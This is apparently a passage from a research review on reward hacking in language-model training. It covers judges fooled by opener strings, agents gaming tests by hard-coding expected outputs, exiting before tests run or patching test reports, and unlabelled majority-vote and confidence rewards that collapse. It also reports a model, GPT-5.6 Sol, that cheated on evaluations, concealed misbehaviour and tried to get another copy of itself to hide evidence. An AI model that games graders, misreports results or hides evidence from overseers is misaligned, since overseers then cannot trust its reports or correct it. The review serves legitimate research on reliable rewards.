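Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered otherwise when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. The researchers then submitted ten such strings to a range of judges, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, later ran similar tests on newer models:

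| Judge | Answer submitted | Accepted as correct | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | "Thought process:" | 73.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | "Thought process:" | 67.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | "Thought process:" | 28.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| o1 | "Thought process:" | 3.4% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude 4 | "Thought process:" | 0.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B | "Thought process:" | 3.2% | Lyu and colleagues |
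| Qwen3.6-35B | "{" | 84.7% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | "Thought process:" | 1.5% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | "{" | 0% | Lyu and colleagues |

The two groups used different questions, so small differences between them mean little. But Qwen3.6-35B, used as a judge, resisted "Thought process:" and accepted another string almost every time, so a test that tried only the first string would have missed the problem.

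Zhao and colleagues repaired their own judges by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to the judges' 160,000 training examples. They report false-positive rates near zero on all ten strings. That holds for the smaller of the two repaired judges on most strings, but the larger one still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on one set of general questions.

Whether a policy finds a flaw depends on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the average number of rewarded responses it earns per training step:

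exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a string that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A string produced 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. In the 36 main training runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Twelve of those runs ended in exploitation, and in all twelve the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in only six.

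In two further runs, the policy initially produced "{" several times as often as "Thought process:", while the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86%. In both runs, "{" spread first and "Thought process:" then replaced it. The training method, GRPO, rewards each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. Once most of those answers are "{", "Thought process:" earns a higher reward than they do on average because the judge accepts it more often.

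The same relative scoring explains why exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where an exploit may be the only one of eight answers to earn a reward. It then gets a weight of 2.5 in the update. On an easy question, correct answers also earn rewards, and if six of the eight answers are rewarded, each of the six gets a weight of only 0.54.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced them unprompted, and 300 steps of training without planting led to no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore predict which known flaw a policy will exploit first, not how often an ordinary training run goes wrong. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw shows that exploitation can happen without planting.

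Judges are easier to fool when they have no reference answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school arithmetic with such a judge, in a setting that discouraged step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree didn't fix this, as they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Those errors are coherent, meaning that the same plausible mistake fools several models at once.

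Judges have similar trouble with agents that report finishing a task they haven't finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how well judges separate these false successes from real ones using AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65 on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, even with the full task specification. Judges also rated agents that admitted failure lower than agents that falsely claimed success. Training an agent on such a judge's ratings would teach it to claim success whether or not it had succeeded.

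For open-ended work, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways policies exploit these judges. A stronger judge helps, but it can't fix an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the version from before training. Such a rubric is an incomplete proxy, like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

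### Program tests as rewards

Code seems to avoid this problem because a computer can run it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a typical set-up in which developers take a real bug from a public repository, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give an agent the bug report. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed.

An agent rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward with code that doesn't work, because the tests check only certain inputs and behaviours and the code can fail on all the others. *SpecBench* (2026) documents agents that built each required feature separately, so that the features passed their own tests but didn't work together. It also found agents that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a lookup table. In both cases the tests ran properly, and their results were accurate for what they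 checked.

Tampering with the grader makes its report false. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes three ways to do this in Python. The submitted code can shut down the test program with a success signal before any test runs. It can also return an object that compares as equal to anything, or include a configuration file that changes "failed" to "passed" in the test report. More tests would expose the lookup table, but they wouldn't catch a program that exits before the tests start.

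Agents can also search for a leaked answer. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) treats this separately from corrupting the report, because an agent that copies a leaked fix may submit code that works perfectly. But the agent learns from the reward to search for leaks, which is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

How often models game tests depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), every coding agent gamed ambiguous problems far more often than clear ones. Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less as they became more capable, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous problems. These results can't rule out that gaming moved to harder tasks instead of declining. *SpecBench* likewise finds a larger gap between visible test results and real function in weaker models. Some of that gap is probably incompetence, since a weak model can pass the visible tests without gaming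 them and still fail to build a working system.

Gui tested recent models from several developers on hard problems after removing every copy of the answer and cutting off the network. Nearly all of them still searched for the answer in the repository's history, in deleted data and across the rest of the disk. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, so the results aren't evidence about everyday work. Gui also defines cheating broadly enough to include listing installed packages. Some of the tasks were build failures, and a programmer might well list packages to repair one.

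### When cheating changes the measurement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when it tested the model in June 2026. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

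METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR can count a model's cheating attempts as failures, discard them, or count them as successes, but it regards none of the results as a robust measurement. Counting them as failures, its standard practice, may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes partly measures skill at beating the scorer, so a developer who selected models by raw score on these tasks would also be selecting for that skill.

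METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. It believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result. In August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on an evaluation from July. Agents in that evaluation worked together for days on ways to get cheating past the scorer, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

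### Does learned gaming spread?

A model that learns to exploit one validator during training may also exploit validators on other tasks and engage in other kinds of misconduct. The evidence is stronger for exploitation carrying over to similar tasks.

Gui argues that models learn to search for answers in training environments that leak them, and keep searching in environments that don't. The behaviour he observed fits that account, but he studied finished models and couldn't compare them with copies that had never trained in a leaky environment. A model might also search because reading a project's history is often a sensible way to start. Lyu and colleagues cite a more direct result from the Countdown-Code experiment. When about 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained gaming, the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. A small amount of gaming in one model's output could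 therefore spread to another model trained on it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* examines how coding agents pass gaming on to one another.

By contrast, planting a pattern in 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples in their own core runs never led the policy to exploit it, and planting it in 1.2% did so in only 2 of 112 cases. Each policy also settled on one pattern or, in a few cases, switched to a second that the judge accepted more often, rather than trying every available flaw. The higher reward explains that switch without any broader change in the model. But a small policy that answers maths questions has few opportunities to misbehave in other ways, so these runs provide little evidence about larger agents.

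The evidence that rewarded cheating spreads to other misconduct comes mostly from models that show several problems at once. Besides cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Rewarded cheating could have led to the concealment, since a model that cheats under supervision gains from hiding it. But both could just as well have come from some other part of training. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing two copies of a model whose training differed only in whether cheating was rewarded.

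METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see, because any worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

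## Training on the majority vote of a model's own answers

Majority-vote training treats a model's most common answer as the correct one, so every update to the model also changes the validator, unlike with a separate reward model or test suite. Two research groups have found that this method can match training on gold labels for hundreds of steps, and that the same runs can then collapse.

### The algorithm

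Two groups published almost the same method at about the same time. Zuo and colleagues call theirs test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call theirs Self-Rewarded Training. In both, the model solves each unlabelled question many times, and the algorithm rewards solutions that match the most frequent answer. It makes solutions with above-average reward for their question more likely and those with below-average reward less likely, then takes a new vote with the updated model.

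If 20 of 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625, so each solution in the majority gets a reward 0.375 above average and each of the others gets one 0.625 below.

Zuo and colleagues draw 64 solutions per question for the vote and train on 32 of them, while Shafayat and colleagues use the same 32 for voting and training. More importantly, the two groups choose their questions differently. Zuo and colleagues train on the test questions, in sets of at most 500, which is legitimate because training doesn't use the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues mostly train on thousands of questions and test on others.

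TTRL raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### Why agreement tracks correctness at first

A mathematics question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model's mistakes tend to be spread over many different answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time. In a sample of 64 answers, the right one gets about 19 votes and each wrong one about 3. The most common answer is therefore almost always right, even though a single answer is wrong 70% of the time.

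Shafayat and colleagues found that the vote was more accurate than the average single answer on three test sets, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. The gap leaves room for training to improve the model, because a model that always gave its majority answer would be as accurate as its vote.

A model can reach the accuracy of its majority vote without training, by sampling many answers and taking the most common. Part of TTRL's gain on mathematics tests is therefore probably accuracy that the vote already had. Shafayat and colleagues found that test-time training improved relatively little on the untrained model's 32-sample vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* has a similar result for a smaller Qwen model on 83 competition problems. After training, the model solved most of the problems that the initial vote had solved,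 but only occasionally solved others. Some of TTRL's gain does come from training, however, since Zuo and colleagues report models that ended up more accurate than their initial vote.

### The sharpening update

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how the majority-vote reward changes a model's answers. They start from the standard objective, in which β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises it has a known form, in which the reference model's probability for each solution is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

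The majority-vote reward is always 1 or 0. Solutions that match the majority are multiplied by k = exp(1/β), and all others by 1. If the majority answer starts with a share p of the probability, the total before rescaling is p × k + (1 − p), so its new share is

new p = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

Every other answer's share is divided by the same total, so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by k, whether or not that answer is correct.

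Suppose k = 2, and the model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. If each round's result becomes the next round's reference model, the shares develop as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
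| 4 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The two answers started with nearly equal shares, but after four rounds the model has nearly stopped giving the right one. If the starting shares were reversed, the same calculation would give the right answer a share of 0.91. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on whatever the model already preferred.

The table shows an ideal case. In practice, each round takes one gradient step, which moves the policy only part of the way to the optimum. The KL penalty does little to slow this movement. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes k equal to e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. With k that large, the ideal update would make the model practically certain after one round, so the pace of training must depend on the size and number of the gradient steps.

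He and colleagues also prove that the majority's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share. The second condition is slightly too weak as stated, because a share can keep rising and still level off below 1. The first condition is doubtful when a vote is close.

### Wrong favourites and unlucky samples

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons a majority label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but another answer may appear more often in the sample.

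The paper analyses questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, m. Let V be the chance that the sample's majority differs from the model's favourite. The label is then wrong with probability V if the favourite is right, and with probability 1 − V if the favourite is wrong. If a single answer is correct with probability ρ,

V ≤ exp(−2m × (ρ − ½)²)

As m grows, V goes to zero, so the chance of a wrong label goes to zero if the favourite answer is right and to 100% if it is wrong.

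The earlier example, with two leading answers at 0.40 and 0.35, behaves the same way. Assume that the other answers are too scattered to win and that ties go either way at random. The approximate chance of a correct label is then:

| Samples in the vote | Right answer at 0.40, wrong at 0.35 | Right answer at 0.35, wrong at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59% | 41% |
| 64 | 68% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

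More samples help only when the right answer is already the model's most likely one. When a wrong answer is more likely, the right answer can win only by luck, and more samples do harm by making a lucky win less likely. A lucky vote can have a lasting effect. At k = 2, one correct label raises the right answer's probability from 0.35 to 0.52 and lowers the wrong answer's from 0.40 to 0.30, so the right answer becomes the most likely one.

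The votes don't show which case applies, and a wrong answer with 90% of the vote looks more reliable than a right one with 40%. The paper's training method therefore deals only with sampling error, by making smaller updates when the vote is close. The plain majority-vote reward doesn't depend on the margin. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that this reward reduces dozens of solutions to a single answer, so a vote of 33 to 31 produces the same label as a unanimous one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that this can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and accepts a majority label only if the vote meets a strict standard.

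### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three other sets of competition questions. Majority-vote training matched the best score of training on gold labels for two of the three training sets, the 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and the 919 from past AIME competitions.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly harder competition problems. Majority-vote training matched gold-label training at first and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the gold-label run's final score. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the gold-label run kept improving slowly. The fall coincided with a jump in the training reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. By step 1,200, the model ended every response with the answer 1, surrounded by unrelated words. The MATH run also collapsed when the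 researchers continued it beyond two epochs, or passes through the data. A small labelled set was enough to show when to stop training.

He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also on DAPO. Early on, it matched or beat the run trained on gold labels on three tests. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per question, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to around step 1,000 (roughly four epochs).

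The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable and that tuning affects only its timing. Its experiments don't quite support that. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models trained on DAPO, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout the run. The model might still have collapsed in a longer run, but the evidence so far shows only that collapse is common.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems, using 16 solutions for each vote. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper prints two of its solutions from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the correct formula for a wheel's top speed. Both solutions then give 0 as the final answer and earn the full reward of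 1, because all the other solutions also ended in 0.

So the model could still work through the science correctly, at least in these two cases. But the vote compares only final answers, and correct working had no effect on the reward.

### Why a constant answer earns full reward

With a large enough sample, a question's average reward is the share of solutions that give the most common answer, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when all the solutions agree. A model that is always right gets that reward on every question, and so does a model that always answers 0. As Shafayat and colleagues explain, giving the same answer to every question is therefore an optimal policy for this reward, and training can be expected to lead to it when it is easier than solving the problems.

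The KL penalty barely discourages the model from always answering 1. Suppose the original model would end its solution with 1 only once in a million tries. Making that answer certain, without changing the rest of the solution, adds 13.8 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.014. If the most common answer previously had 40% of the votes, complete agreement raises the average reward by 0.6.

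Sharpening alone doesn't explain the constant answer, though. The update treats each question separately, so it would reinforce whichever answer was most common for that question at the start. For a model to answer 1 to everything, the majority answer has to change on most questions.

A plausible reason is that the model uses the same parameters for every question. When the answer 1 wins the vote on some questions, the reward makes it slightly more likely on others too. This makes no difference on an easy question, where 80% of solutions agree on another answer. But on a hard question, the leading answer may have 6% of the vote and 1 may have 5%, so a small increase is enough to change the winner. Training then rewards 1 on that question too, which makes it more likely on still other questions.

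Two further experiments by Shafayat and colleagues fit this account. The model didn't collapse within three epochs when they trained it on only the easiest third of DAPO, whether they chose those problems by gold labels or by how strongly the original model's solutions agreed. However, the reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from, and they say longer training could still end in collapse.

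In the other experiment, the original model's majority vote on each question was taken once, and the labels then stayed fixed. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a constant answer earns a reward only on questions with that label. The model still learns from wrong labels, but it can't change the labels to match its new answers.

### Small sets of questions

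Whether training collapses can depend on the size of the training set. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random samples of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repeats with different random seeds.

He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises them without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and it was about twice that with 512 problems.

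Shafayat and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the stability of test-time training. Once all the solutions to a question agree, every reward equals the average and the question no longer changes the model. Training on a small set soon reaches that point, but in a large set there are still questions on which the solutions disagree, and the easiest way to make them all agree may be to give the same answer to every question. The two explanations are compatible, and both would help account for TTRL's success on small test sets.

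A small set doesn't guarantee improvement, however. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tests TTRL with five models on six benchmarks. It reports the accuracy at the end of training, which is what a user without gold labels would get, instead of the best score along the way. TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four and collapsed in three.

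Two of the three collapses happened on the AIME 2025 exam, which has just 30 questions. Before training, the models involved answered fewer than 1% of them correctly. The largest fall without a recorded collapse was from 39.5% to 10.9%, by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,351 mathematics questions from a general-knowledge benchmark.

Training can improve a model even when few of the labels are correct. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority vote was wrong, and it still improved on other tests, because an update on one problem can also change the model's answers to others.

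### Rewards for confidence

Majority voting works only when a program can extract final answers and tell whether they match. A reward based on the model's confidence in its own text avoids this requirement. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the reward is higher when those probabilities are more concentrated. He and colleagues compared several versions with majority voting, again using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO:

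| Reward | How to raise it without being right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Write less | Very short answers |
| Low average entropy (uncertainty) per token | Add predictable text | Repetition |
| Self-certainty, the average distance from a uniform distribution | Make every prediction more confident | Gradual decline |
| Majority vote | Always give the same answer | Gradual decline |

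The first failure is that the reward favours short responses, even if every step of a longer one is sound, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35, while a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003.

Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates an incentive to pad. If a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats a phrase for another 300 almost perfectly predictable tokens, the average falls to about 0.125. This improves the score by a factor of four, although the repetition adds nothing to the solution.

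The clearest demonstration of sharpening used one of these entropy rewards instead of a vote. He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 epochs, then checked the answer each copy gave when it always picked the most likely next token. Training changed whether that answer was correct on only three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong.

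Confidence rewards also seem more fragile than voting. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* compares TTRL with RENT, which rewards low entropy, on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. RENT collapsed in 11 of them and TTRL in three. Both methods trained on eight solutions per question, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. A model can lower its entropy by changing any token in its response, whereas only the final answer counts in a vote.

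The evidence on self-certainty is mixed. He and colleagues rank it with majority voting as the slowest reward to degrade, but in experiments by Rahman and colleagues it collapsed in every setting, after roughly 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since He and colleagues chose settings separately for each reward. They also compared the rewards over a single epoch, which is only about 250 steps if the batches were the same size as in their longest run, so the two results may be closer than they look.

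### Why some models last longer

He et al. measured how long different models took to collapse under majority-vote training on DAPO. They count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards match those that gold labels would give. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with gold labels.

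The proposed explanation is that a model trains longer before collapsing when its confidence matches its correctness, because its most common answer is then right on more questions. Sharpening the model towards that answer therefore helps more often than it hurts. Earlier training seems to matter a great deal. Under the default settings, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on examples of good responses improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200. The model that never collapsed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is related to it but had learned from worked reasoning.

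He and colleagues recommend the collapse step as a quick way to choose a model for reinforcement learning. Measuring it on all seven models used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. They also say it needs no gold labels, but its definition compares rewards with gold labels, so somebody has to supply them or find another sign of collapse. Seven models are also a small sample for a general rule.

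Rahman and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models and found that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved reliably under majority voting. That model had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. They suggest that the decisive property is faithful reasoning, meaning that a solution's working supports its final answer. Training reward rose faster for Llama models than for Qwen models, but even Llama's correct answers often came with working that didn't justify them, which suggests memorisation. The variety of a model's solutions didn't predict success, since Llama's were more varied than Qwen's.

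Comparing model families can't show which difference between them matters, so Rahman and colleagues also changed a model before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using full written reasoning for one version and only final solutions for the other. Only the version trained on the reasoning improved under majority voting. Training the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the improvement larger, but wasn't enough to produce one without the written reasoning.

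This is good evidence that preparation can determine whether majority voting helps, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, since practice with worked reasoning probably also makes the first votes more accurate. It is also unclear how long the improvement lasts, because the study's standard runs had 496 updates, and Qwen2.5-3B seemed to train normally on science questions for about that long before it began answering 0.

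## When training on wrong labels still works

Majority-vote training can improve a model for hundreds of steps even though many of the labels are wrong. Noisy test results, incorrect answer keys and even random rewards have also produced gains. Lasting damage seems to depend less on how common the errors are than on whether they keep pushing the model in the same direction.

### When noise only slows learning

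For a pass/fail validator, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce the two to one number:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect validator, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

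They then work out how training changes p, the share of bad answers that a model gives to a question. Their equation applies to training with GRPO:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall.
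- If J is below zero, the share rises towards 100%.

Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows training but does not change the final result, except on questions that the model never gets right, where training has no right answers to reinforce. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect validator.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, it solved:

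| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

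The two settings with J = 0.3 also ended 1.4 points apart, which the equation may explain. On a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 if the validator's only errors are rejecting right answers and 0.44 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. Learning therefore starts about 2.3 times as fast in the first case.

The prediction of equal final accuracy assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull toward the reference model. Noise reduces J, which weakens the pull of the reward and so lowers final accuracy as well.

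J doesn't predict how much noise a particular model can take. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty validators, including experiments by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J still averaged 0.4.

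### Filtering synthetic data

For much the same reason, a weak filter can help a model that learns from its own output. Training on synthetic data can severely degrade a model, a problem called model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows how selecting among the synthetic examples can prevent this.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a filter passes 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model learns to reproduce exactly what passes, the odds of a right answer double each round. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Without the filter, it would stay at 60% at best.

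*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) uses linear regression to analyse repeated retraining with an imperfect and possibly biased filter. It shows that filtering can make the model strictly better in the short term, depending on the number of synthetic examples and the filter's bias and selectivity.

A small bias can take many rounds to do visible damage. In the same example, suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong in a way that the filter always passes, and the filter treats all other answers as before.

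| Round | Right answers | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 93% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 87% | −0.20 |
| 17 | 57% | −0.20 |
| 30 | 7% | −0.20 |

For five rounds, the filter is clearly better than no filter. By then it has removed most of the ordinary wrong answers, so those that remain are mostly the kind it always passes. J turns negative and accuracy starts to fall, even though the filter hasn't changed.

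### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J can therefore drift during training, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments flipped results at fixed rates, so the model's behavior could not change J.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one flaw at a time to an exact validator. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting right answers written in a common mathematical format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

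Another flaw made the validator accept wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed, which put J close to zero. Learning then stalled, as Rad's equation would predict.

The equation fails for the third kind of flaw, where the validator accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and otherwise worked mostly as before, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and then made up the code's output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with the exact validator.

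Neither word made the validator reject a right answer, so TPR stayed at 100% and J could not fall below zero, but the model still collapsed. A response in the "python" style always earned the reward, while ordinary working earned it only when the answer was right, so training favoured the style that produced wrong answers. Rad's equation leaves this out because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing.

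A model will learn to exploit a flaw only if doing so is reliably rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that the model didn't exploit a version of the flaw that worked only half the time.

### A test suite with real gaps

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, whereas Egashira and colleagues planted theirs. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and a wrong program that passes a task's tests once will pass them every time.

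Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. One copy earned rewards for passing the original tests, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would be acceptable.

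On 292 new tasks, the copy trained on the weak tests finished 0.20 points behind, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points. This is good evidence against a large average loss. But the models improved by only about 2 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points. Anyone choosing between the two copies by training reward would have picked the one trained on the weak tests, even though it performed no better on new tasks.

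The wrongly rewarded programs were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked whether those that passed the weak tests also passed the larger set. This check flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others.

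Not all of those failures came from bugs in the programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 of the wrongly rewarded programs and confirmed that 48% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest included acceptable programs that had failed because of faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. Even a suite with 105 tests per task did not reliably identify which of these programs were broken.

The share of rewards going to wrong programs was already near its long-run level in the first steps of training, and it showed no growth when training continued to 800 steps. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made, and found no sign that it had learned to exploit them.

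Some tasks may still have suffered. On the 47 new MBPP tasks that the same check flagged, training on the larger test set led by 1.6 points, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. Zhang did this analysis after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the result didn't clearly replicate in two other model families.

These were small models on short tasks, where an honest attempt often passes. The result is evidence that a validator can reward many wrong programs without doing much harm on average, but it is weak evidence about how a stronger agent would behave with time to look for gaps in the validator.

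### Wrong answer keys

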